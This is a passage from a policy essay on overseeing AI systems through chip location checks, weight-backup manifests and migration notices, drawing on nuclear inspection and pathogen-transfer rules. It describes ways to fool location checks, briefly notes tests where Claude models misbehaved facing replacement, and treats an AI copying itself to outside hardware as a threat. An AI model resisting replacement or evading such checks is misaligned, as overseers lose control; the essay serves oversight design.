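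The result in Tokyo depends on the assumption about fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same 9.3 milliseconds gives a limit of about 1,400 km, which includes parts of northeastern China, so the honest Japanese owner would fail the check. IAPS thinks this could happen to more than half of chips with honest owners if the authorities used the vacuum speed. The authorities could avoid many of these failures by placing a server in Tokyo as well.

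Using several servers narrows down the location. The round-trip time to each server limits how far away the chip can be, which gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) applied this idea to websites before anyone proposed it for AI chips. Its method looks up where a web server claims to be, then picks three measuring machines that surround that place. It also allows for delays at the edges of the network, which earlier research had put at about 5 milliseconds. If the round trip includes all of that delay, the maximum distance at fibre speed increases by 500 km.

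A five-millisecond delay matters far more near a border than it does in Australia. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need a reply within about one millisecond. IAPS recommends placing the servers inside data centres to avoid such delays. It estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough to check for smuggling worldwide, with more near restricted countries.

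### How an owner could cheat

To make a chip look closer than it is, its owner has to make the signal faster, and the speed of light limits how fast it can be. IAPS worries that owners could use dark fibre, which is unused cable that companies can lease for their own traffic. A private cable from Kaliningrad to Gdansk might cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. But a private cable would not help the buyer in Shanghai pretend that the chip is in Tokyo. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight cable would need nearly 14 milliseconds for the round trip, while the round trip to the Tokyo chip takes 9.3. Dark fibre is more useful against a system that estimates the most likely location from normal internet speeds, because signals on a private cable arrive faster than normal.

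An owner can always delay the signal. This cannot make a chip outside a strict limit appear to be inside it, but it can mislead a system that estimates locations. IAPS cites research in which added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Anyone who takes over the measuring servers can also falsify the apparent location by reporting false times.

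Stealing the chip's key would be a more complete attack. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key with a laser microscope or a focused ion beam. A cheap computer in the permitted country could then use the key to answer every challenge while the chip ran elsewhere. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which are hard to copy. Their program makes parts of the chip race to a shared counter, and their order of arrival differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better of two runs.

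The method's weakness is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the delays that reveal a location last a few thousandths of a second. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to conceal a move of about 2,900 km if signals travel through fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that a cheat might speed up the program, and they call for more testing. At present the method looks better at identifying a chip than at locating it.

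The easiest way to evade a delay-based location check is not to answer it. A chip in a crate or warehouse has no connection and cannot reply, so a smuggler can move it without triggering an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these checks work only after someone installs the chip in a data centre. Authorities can learn something from a missing reply only if they have a record of which chips should be replying.

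That is the main argument for a chip registry. IAPS suggests that each entry might contain the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it is used. Avellar and Grunewald would have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, run the registry. A smuggler would then need chips registered near their true location, since it would be very hard to disguise that a chip registered in Canada was running in South Africa.

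A registry also makes physical checks possible. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. Avellar and Grunewald think data centres could do this because they already replace faulty chips regularly. The same test would not work for a file that anyone can copy.

Inspectors can visit the building instead, but they have to do more than read labels. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved replacing servers that had already been shipped with ones that didn't work but had genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that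 the equipment actually runs.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress had yet to vote on the final package.

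The Act may require less than its name suggests. Eastland describes the mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists the options as inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. A sworn statement about where chips are is much the same kind of evidence as an AI operator's own location report. If the department accepted sworn statements, the law could take full effect without any chip responding to a challenge.

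The Act also differs from an AI reporting duty in who would receive the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Act, says that companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under a reporting duty, an AI system's overseer would routinely receive its location, even if nothing had gone wrong. Someone who accepts the Act because it limits what the authorities receive could therefore consistently reject the reporting duty.

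Nvidia has moved ahead of the law with its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional service for monitoring the condition of chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. BIS could then check the identity and location of these companies' chips during audits.

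Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to install it. The program runs on the customer's own servers. Nvidia says the program can check cryptographically whether a chip is genuine and its built-in software unaltered, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H200, but cannot run this check on them.

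In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track chips, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It has since decided to require customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes the industry's objection harder to defend, at least for estimating which country a chip is in.

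Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip software to cost under $1 million to develop and the servers to cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier estimated that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small for an industry in which Nvidia alone takes in tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

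The objection about security is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have neither backdoors (hidden ways in) nor kill switches (means of disabling them remotely), according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A feature that only signs a random number is not a kill switch, and Infobae notes that the Act would not allow anyone to disable a diverted chip. But owners have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control, because Foster plans to propose a law requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, and IAPS also discusses disabling chips whose location nobody can verify.

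Chinese officials have also objected, warning Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Their concern is understandable when an American company owns the measuring servers and an American agency audits the results. An international overseer that wanted Chinese operators to take part would probably need servers and keys that both governments could inspect. China could also switch to chips of its own design, which Nvidia's software could not locate.

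### What a located chip leaves unknown

All of these checks locate a chip but do not show which model is running on it. A chip in Oslo sends the same signed reply whether it is forecasting the weather, running a dangerous AI system or doing nothing. Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence lists temperature, power use, errors and the state of the chip's built-in software, but no way to identify the model. Identifying the model requires the chip to attest to the software it is running, which is a separate and harder problem.

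The difference is greatest when a model moves. In the earlier example of a system that moves from eight chips in Dublin to eight in Oslo, each chip would pass its location check before, during and after the migration, and the registry would need no correction. Chip tracking could reveal this move only indirectly, for instance if one site's power use fell as the other's rose.

Delay-based checks on storage have a similar gap. Companies already use them to check where customers' data is stored, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A quick reply shows that a server is nearby but not that it holds the backup, and a copy on a disconnected disk sends no reply.

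The checks still help an overseer test an operator's report. If the operator states that its model runs on 64 chips in Oslo and gives their serial numbers, the overseer can look them up in the registry and test whether they are near Oslo. This would make it fairly risky for the operator to give a false address. The overseer would still have to take the operator's word that the model runs on those chips and no others.

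## Which backups must be declared, and whether the list can be complete

An operator could meet the simplest reporting duty by stating that the latest backup was made at two o'clock last night and is in a storage account in Toronto. That would be enough for an overseer to restore the system after a fire, but to stop the system for good, the overseer needs to know where every copy is. A duty to declare every copy is much harder to write, obey and check.

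The two duties also require different proof. An operator can prove that a backup exists by showing it to an auditor, but nothing it can show would prove that there are no others.

### What counts as a copy

Any stored copy that can restart the system counts as a backup, including many files that an engineer wouldn't call one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, examines how developers could protect weights from theft. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, the RAND report identifies five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and customers' own premises. One model may have copies in all five.

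During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Saving once an hour during a sixty-day run would produce 1,440 checkpoints, though engineers would normally delete most of them. Checkpoints become more capable as training proceeds, from barely forming a sentence to nearly matching the finished model. A workable rule might cover only checkpoints that are saved once the model is capable enough to worry the overseer and that the operator keeps for more than a week.

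Once the model is in service, the operator may store a copy beside each group of serving machines, because reading two terabytes over a network at every start is slow. A service with 300 groups would then have 300 copies, and the number would change with demand. If the operator listed each copy, the list would be out of date within a day. Declaring the site, the number of machines and the file they all load would be more practical.

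Compressed versions need their own entries. If the rule covered only exact copies, an operator could delete the 16-bit original, keep a 4-bit version and truthfully report that it had no copies left. Fine-tuned versions, made by training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, usually keep most of the original's abilities, so an overseer who wants to stop the original should normally want to stop them too. Some fine-tuning methods store only the changes in a small separate file, which is useless without the original and hardly counts as a copy.

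Models trained on another model's outputs are harder to classify. In this process, called distillation, a developer collects many of the first model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model can have a different design and share none of the first one's weights, yet it may acquire the ability that made the first one dangerous. RAND treats distillation as a separate way to steal a model's abilities, one that remains possible no matter how well a company guards its files. But calling every such model a copy would be too broad, because so much text on the internet now comes from language models that any new model learns something from older ones. An operator could reasonably list as relatives the models it deliberately trained on another's outputs, but it can't list those that outsiders trained on answers from its public service.

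If the operator has encrypted a backup and destroyed the only key, nobody can restart the system from it, so the file no longer counts as a backup. If the key survives, an overseer needs to know where it is, either to use the backup or to make it useless.

| File | Does restoring need it? | Does stopping need it? | How an operator could declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest full backup | Yes | Yes | Individually |
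| Older dated backups | Yes, after slow corruption | Yes | Individually |
| Training checkpoints | Rarely | Yes, if capable enough | Only those kept for longer than a set time |
| Copies on serving machines | No | Yes | By site and number of machines |
| Compressed versions | As a stopgap | Yes | Individually, with a link to the original |
| Fine-tuned versions | If customers rely on them | Usually | Individually, with a link to the original |
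| Models trained on its outputs | No | If they have the dangerous ability | On a separate list |
| Weights published for download | Anyone can fetch them | Yes, but nobody can collect them all | No one can file a full list |

Nobody has the duty in the last row, because Mistral can't say where everyone who downloaded Large 4 has put it. RAND leaves public models out of its study because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. A leak has much the same effect. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. After a leak, the company can still use the list of its own copies to restore the system, but the list is almost no help in stopping it.

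### Copies of retired models

A retired model may still exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable at other AI companies.

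Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists safety among its reasons. In tests, some Claude models were inclined to misbehave when they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other recourse. Anthropic also cites users who value a particular model, researchers who want to study it, and the models' possible welfare. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process.

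If an overseer removed a system from the register when its public service ended, Opus 3 would have been removed in January 2026 while its weights stayed on disk. The duty to declare a system should therefore last until the operator deletes the last copy. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights only for as long as the company exists, so the register would also have to record who takes them over if it closes.

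Promises like this also conflict with the power to shut a system down permanently. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out so dangerous that the company has to shut it down at once. Keeping its weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the AI or a related model could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not honour its promise in such a case. The company may not be free to decide, since a court or regulator can order a developer to keep weights that an overseer wants deleted.

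### How a manifest works

A manifest is a declared list of copies, each with its place, date and digital fingerprint. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole content of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints, so the chance that two different files share one is negligible.

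An audit could go as follows.

1. The operator calculates the fingerprint of each file and writes it in the manifest with the file's place, date, size and version. For a backup of an agent, it also records which weights belong with which memory file.
2. The operator signs the manifest and sends it to the overseer, who records when it arrived.
3. An auditor chooses an entry and goes to the declared place.
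4. The auditor reads the file from the disk there and recalculates the fingerprint with their own software.
5. If the two fingerprints match, the declared copy is there and nobody has changed it since the operator made the entry.

The auditor has to do the calculation, because an operator that had deleted the file could still recite the fingerprint from its own manifest. At two gigabytes a second, reading the 16-bit version of Large 4 takes about 18 minutes. For a remote check, the operator can divide the file into a million blocks and combine their fingerprints into a single one for the manifest. The auditor then asks for blocks at random, and the operator has to send each with enough of the other fingerprints to show that it belongs to the declared file. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and the auditor asks for *k* of them, the chance of noticing is

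$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 1 per cent of the file is missing, an auditor who makes 300 requests has a 95 per cent chance of noticing. The remote check shows that the operator can still produce the file, but not which building the file is in, since the operator could fetch the blocks from somewhere else.

Fingerprints are a very poor way to find undeclared copies, though they are very good for confirming declared ones. If somebody changed the last bit of one parameter in the 16-bit version of Large 4, which contains almost 17 trillion bits, the model's answers would not noticeably change, but the file's fingerprint would be completely different. An auditor who searched every disk in a building for the declared fingerprint would miss the altered file, along with any compressed or fine-tuned versions.

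A more tolerant search could compare the parameters themselves, because rounding weights leaves them close to the originals. This would catch many altered copies on disks that the auditor can read. It would miss encrypted copies, which look like random data to anyone without the key, and copies on disks that the auditor hasn't found.

### Twelve declared copies and one omitted

Suppose an operator declares twelve copies of a model, with five in Dublin, five in Oslo and two in Toronto. A thirteenth copy is on a portable drive. An engineer in Dublin put the 4-bit version there in April to test it on an office computer, and then left for another job. Nobody at the company remembers the drive, so the list is incomplete even though nobody lied to the overseer.

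The auditor visits all three cities and recalculates twelve fingerprints, and all of them match. They would also have matched if the managers had hidden the drive on purpose.

Checking more entries helps only to find errors in the list. If one of the twelve entries were false, an auditor who checked four at random would have a one in three chance of finding it, and one who checked all twelve would certainly find it. Neither auditor would find the thirteenth copy this way, because it isn't on the list.

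Now the overseer orders the company to shut the model down permanently. The company deletes twelve copies, and the auditor confirms each deletion. A year later someone finds the drive, connects it to four GPUs and runs the model again. If the overseer had instead wanted to restore the model, any one of the twelve copies might have been enough, and the missing entry would not have mattered.

An auditor could do somewhat better inside a known building by filling all the spare disk space with random numbers and asking for them back, since a disk full of those numbers has no room for a hidden model. But this check would miss the portable drive, which was in somebody's desk. The auditor's best chance of learning about the drive is another record, such as a storage log showing that someone read the whole 4-bit file in April, when no entry in the manifest accounts for that read.

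### How inspectors checked South Africa's list

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors recall settling on the words "correct" and "complete". A declaration is correct if the country has what it lists. It is complete if there is also no undeclared material or activity. The twelve matching fingerprints show that a manifest is correct.

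South Africa's nuclear inventory was the subject of an early and thorough check for completeness. The country signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1991, and that month the agency's member states asked for a check that the inventory was complete. South Africa declared its nuclear material in October. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior inspectors carried out the check.

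The team mainly used a material balance. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and separates it into a part richer in uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and a part that is poorer in it. The plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts have to add up:

$$\text{U-235 fed in} = \text{U-235 in enriched product} + \text{U-235 in depleted uranium} + \text{losses}$$

If the right-hand side is too small, somebody has mismeasured or removed material. To work out the balance, the team needed accounts and operating records for the whole life of the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. South Africa's first offer of records was not enough, so the team asked for more, including the plant's electricity consumption. It checked the records at random and closely examined the periods when production had fluctuated.

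The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors in PNNL's oral history say they reconstructed fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. They also took samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which confirmed the dates partly from the ink. One inspector had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the writers' habits and didn't think anyone could fake them.

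Even so, the uranium balance showed an apparent discrepancy at each of the two enrichment plants, which the team thought might come from poor measurement. The pilot plant's managers had never measured the depleted uranium carefully because it was worth so little. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

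Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six and started a seventh, then dismantled them all before it signed the agreement. The uranium from the bombs had gone back to the atomic energy corporation in time for the first declaration. The inventory of highly enriched uranium may therefore have been correct from the start, but it didn't show what the uranium had been used for. The team had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa had dug two shafts for underground tests, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there.

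The quantity of uranium might eventually have revealed the programme. One inspector recalls that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than it could have needed for its research reactor.

By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections and had examined many thousands of records. It was satisfied with the balance at the pilot plant but had not resolved the discrepancy at the plant for low-enriched uranium. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), Olli Heinonen notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. That was 19 years after South Africa's declaration, even though the country had let inspectors go wherever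 they asked.

### What carries over to files

A material balance can reveal that uranium has left a plant, because the plant then holds less than its records show. The method doesn't carry over to model weights, because copying a weights file leaves the original in place.

In the South African case, the bomb programme's papers are a closer parallel to weights than its uranium. They showed which part went where and would have made it easier for anyone who kept them to build the weapons again. The inspectors followed trucks full of these papers into the desert and watched them burn. South African officials said that, for security reasons, they had never allowed copies. "If there had been copies, there might be – we don't know," one inspector says in PNNL's oral history. The team could account for fifteen years of uranium but had to rely on the officials' statement that the papers had not been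 copied. A similar statement about weights would be harder to rely on, because a weights file is much easier to copy than a truckload of documents.

The team counted a part as destroyed only if nobody could put it back together faster or more cheaply than they could build a new one. By that standard, deleting a model's weights destroys the model only if no copy remains, because loading a copy takes minutes, while training the model again takes thousands of chips.

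The IAEA's use of old records can be applied to AI, with some changes. A reporting rule could require operators to log every time someone reads, copies or deletes a weights file, and to keep the logs for as long as any copy exists, so that an overseer doesn't have to rely on luck as the IAEA did. Computer logs have no ink that can be dated, so an operator could fabricate fifteen years of them in an afternoon. To prevent this, the operator could send the overseer a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log that evening. The operator could still omit entries on the day, but it couldn't rewrite the log years later after learning what the auditor was looking for.

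The overseer would also need records that the operator keeps for other purposes, like South Africa's records of electricity use. Cloud bills, disk purchases and a network company's traffic figures might all be useful. Gaps are most likely where nobody thought records were worth keeping. South Africa kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into its weapons programme, because officials regarded it as ordinary metal. Engineers may well see old checkpoints and test copies as equally ordinary and not record them.

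Network limits offer a partial substitute for the material balance. If the equipment at a site can send out at most *L* bytes a second and the smallest usable version of the model has *S* bytes, then the number of copies *n* that could have left by the network in time *T* is limited:

$$n \le \frac{L \times T}{S}$$

A limit of one megabyte a second on outgoing data would let about 2.6 terabytes leave in 30 days, enough for one 16-bit copy of Large 4 or eleven copies of the volunteers' smallest version. Without the limit, a 10-gigabit line could carry more than 1,500 full copies in the same time. The limit would not hinder an ordinary chat service, since one megabyte a second is roughly 250,000 tokens of English text a second.

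RAND includes hardware limits on output in the second-highest of its five security levels, but the experts it interviewed argued heatedly about them. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The formula's main weakness as a check on whether the list is complete is that it counts only copies that leave over the network. It misses a copy carried out on a drive, and whoever holds one copy outside can make any number of others, so the overseer would have to show that not even one had left. At one megabyte a second, the smallest version of Large 4 could be copied out in less than three days, so somebody would have to account for nearly all of the traffic.

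In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that one of the main difficulties in verifying any AI agreement is that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. They prefer to base verification on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms. The history of nuclear inspection supports their caution about lists. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that replaced it, which has had no known major failure, relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and makes it politically easier to inspect a suspect site. Intelligence agencies can look for a secret enrichment plant in satellite images, but they can't look for a backup disk that way.

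### Whether the list helps thieves

A complete manifest would help anyone who wants to steal the model by showing where to look for less secure copies. RAND warns that an attacker can steal one of these copies however good the security is elsewhere. Listing the address of a large data centre gives away little, because the building is hard to hide. But a backup in an ordinary office or a rented storage account may get much of its protection from how few people know it is there.

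The risk is greater because no developer could be confident of keeping out the most capable attackers. RAND's highest security level, SL5, means a system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the few states with the strongest hackers, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach that level. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies and chip suppliers, working on a technical plan. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which developers would still have to implement and test.

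RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond weights and covers how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A thief who learned enough of these could train a similar model from scratch, and no manifest of the original would include it.

The overseer would have to guard the list as carefully as the operator guards the weights. At its second-highest security level, RAND already advises developers to treat the details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, and a reporting duty would send some of those details to another organisation. The South African case also gives some reason for worry. The lead inspector says his notes on the dismantled bombs were detailed enough that someone who had them would be "ready to do it all over again". The notes went into the director general's safe in Vienna and passed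 from one director to the next, and the inspector no longer knows what has happened to them.

One reply is that operators need the list for their own security. A company can't protect copies it has forgotten, and an engineer who had to account for every copy of the weights might have found the drive in Dublin and wiped it. This is a good argument for making the list, but it doesn't show that operators should give it to anyone else.

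A sealed register would keep the addresses with the operator until the overseer needed them. The operator writes the manifest, adds a long random number and sends the overseer only a fingerprint of the result. A thief who broke into the overseer's computers would learn nothing about the locations. If the overseer later has reason to look, the operator hands over the manifest and the random number, and the overseer recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the manifest. The method fails if the operator has gone bankrupt or refuses to cooperate.

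A split register deals with those cases. The overseer holds an encrypted copy of the manifest, and five parties each hold a share of the key. Any three shares can open it. The parties might be the regulator, a court, an auditor, a foreign agency and the operator. A thief would have to steal the copy from the overseer and shares from three of the parties. In an emergency, however, three parties would have to act together quickly, because a model can move to another city in half an hour.

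Baker answers the security objection with a historical precedent. Nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He argues that states that accepted this could probably accept disclosing data centres. The argument is weaker for backups, because an army guards a missile base, and a spy who gets inside for an hour can't copy a missile as they might copy a backup.

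The overseer could also adopt a rule of access on cause, under which the operator would routinely report only the number of copies and the countries they are in, and would open its full manifest and buildings when the overseer had a specific reason. The IAEA worked partly in this way in South Africa. It visited Vastrap because of information it had received, and said in 1992 that it would ask to see any other place if new information pointed there. For model weights, most of that information would have to come from people who work with the files, since hardly anyone else would know that a copy was missing from the list. The overseer would therefore need to protect employees who came forward.

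## When a move to new hardware must be notified

Migration notices keep an operator's manifest up to date. Requiring one at every change of hardware works for a model on a single machine in a laboratory. But a commercial service starts and stops instances on different machines all day, so most of its notices would describe moves that don't matter to the overseer. The rule therefore needs a trigger, meaning an event that obliges the operator to report.

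### Four possible triggers

A rule could require notice when the system moves to a new machine, site, country or controller. The controller is whoever can switch the machine off or lock its users out. For rented hardware, the controller is the cloud company, and the operator only has an account with it.

To estimate how many notices each trigger would produce, suppose a company runs one model on the following terms. All the figures are invented.

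- The service has 300 instances at the afternoon peak and 150 at night, each on its own eight-GPU machine, so the company starts 150 instances every day.
- Faults and repairs push 2 per cent of the 300 onto another machine each day, which adds six starts.
- The company rents from two cloud companies, in Ireland, Norway and Canada.
- It moves into two new data centres a year. Once a month it also rents extra capacity for a few days at a site it hasn't used before. One of these 14 sites is in a new country.
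- It replaces one of its cloud companies every two years.

| Trigger | Notices a year | A move it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New machine | About 57,000 | None, if the operator files every notice |
| New site | 14 | From one hall of a data centre to another |
| New country | 1 | From Dublin to Cork |
| New controller | One every two years | From Dublin to Oslo with the same cloud company |

The figure for machines comes almost entirely from the daily swing in demand. If the service ran 300 instances day and night, the company would file about 2,200 notices a year. Counting agents separately would increase the number of notices. If 100,000 agents each send 50 requests a day and each request goes to whichever machine is free, a rule that counted every request as a move to new hardware would require about five million notices a day.

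A migration takes a system to hardware it did not use before, but "before" could mean immediately before the move or at any time in the past. Suppose the cloud companies choose from a pool of 2,000 machines. Under the second reading, the company would file at most 2,000 notices, most of them in the first month or so, even though its instances would keep moving every day. The overseer would not learn when the model returned to a machine it had used earlier.

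A computer can read the 57,000 notices that the machine trigger would produce, but a notice about a suspicious move would look much like the others. Records of individual machines are probably more useful as a log that the cloud company keeps and hands over on request.

The controller trigger produces the fewest notices and covers the moves an overseer has most reason to fear, such as a theft or an AI copying itself to somebody else's hardware. It can also apply when no file moves. If one cloud company buys another, every instance on the acquired machines has a new controller. But it misses the move from Dublin to Oslo within one cloud company, so an official who wanted to cut the power would go to the wrong country. Requiring a notice for either a new site or a new controller would cover both cases, and this company would have to file 14 or 15 notices a year.

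The same rule must cover stored copies and running ones. The forgotten portable drive in Dublin would have required a site notice if the office wasn't on the company's list, but an engineer thinking only about a quick test would probably not have filed one.

### Before or after the move

Notice is easiest to give after the move. If the operator has 24 hours to file it, the overseer's list may be up to a day out of date, which is good enough for planning inspections but poor in an emergency. If each transfer takes 28 minutes, an operator could in principle move Mistral Large 4 about 50 times before the first notice is due.

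If the operator has to give notice before a move, the overseer can ask questions while the copy is still on its old hardware. Advance notice also makes evasion easier to prove, because any unannounced move is a breach. Under a rule that allows notice afterwards, an operator caught partway through a move can claim it was about to report it. Because data centres sometimes flood or catch fire, the rule would need an exception that lets operators move a copy first in an emergency and report within, say, an hour. Some operators would be tempted to overuse the exception, but an overseer can easily check whether there was a flood or fire.

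Prior approval lets the overseer refuse a move, but it also makes the overseer partly responsible for the service. If an official takes two days to approve a move and the hospitals lose their delivery agent in the meantime, the hospitals will blame the official. Whether approval is practical depends on the trigger. Fifty services like the invented one would need about 700 approvals a year under the site trigger and more than 2.8 million under the machine trigger.

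### How the United States approves shipments of pathogens

American laboratories already work under a system of prior approval for select agents, the government's term for dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax bacteria, the Ebola virus and ricin. Stix and colleagues reviewed several safety-critical industries for lessons about AI. They focused particularly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered the most similar to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

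The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, run the programme together. The regulation for animal diseases, eCFR's *§ 121.16 Transfers*, sets the deadlines, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins APHIS/CDC Form 2 Instructions* explain who fills in what.

1. The laboratory that wants the agent completes the first part of the form. It names itself, the sender, the agent and the carrier.
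2. CDC or APHIS approves or refuses the transfer. An approval lasts 30 days and lapses at once if any of the facts behind it change.
3. The sender adds the number of containers, the shipping date and the tracking number. One copy goes in the parcel and another to the agency.
4. An approved person at the receiving laboratory opens the parcel, checks the contents and returns the last part of the form within two business days.
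5. If the parcel has not come within 48 hours of the expected time, the recipient must report this immediately.

A written report has to follow within seven days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021).

The recipient files first because the agency's main concern is whether the destination is fit to hold the agent. Only registered laboratories may receive one. The sender doesn't always have to be registered, because a hospital laboratory may unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. Of the transfers approved in 2024, 22 began with such a discovery by an unregistered laboratory. An AI rule could provide a similar route for a company that finds a stray copy of a model on its servers and wants to hand it over.

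The regulation also uses the other two timings, notice before the event and notice after it. Laboratories send one another samples to test whether staff can identify an agent, and the sender needs no approval if it tells the agency at least seven days ahead. The recipient's confirmation is given afterwards.

The programme's trigger depends mainly on who holds the agent. Two registered researchers at the same institution can exchange a sample without the form. The agencies track places through the registration, which covers the rooms where the work happens, and an institution must amend it before adding a laboratory room. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 58 amendments to addresses, buildings and rooms, and 231 transfers, 47 of which laboratories cancelled before shipping anything. With 230 registered institutions, that is about one approved transfer per institution per year.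 Under the machine trigger, the invented AI service would produce nearly 250 notices for every transfer the whole programme approves.

For a model moving from Dublin to Oslo, the company that controls the Oslo machines would apply and give the fingerprint of the file it expected. The Dublin company would report when it sent the file, and staff in Oslo would recalculate the fingerprint on arrival and confirm it. Since the transfer should take half an hour, the overseer might ask questions if it had heard nothing after an hour, instead of waiting 48 hours. Two companies would then have filed matching accounts of the move, so neither could easily leave it out. This safeguard disappears when one company owns both data centres, which is also when the pathogen rules don't require the form.

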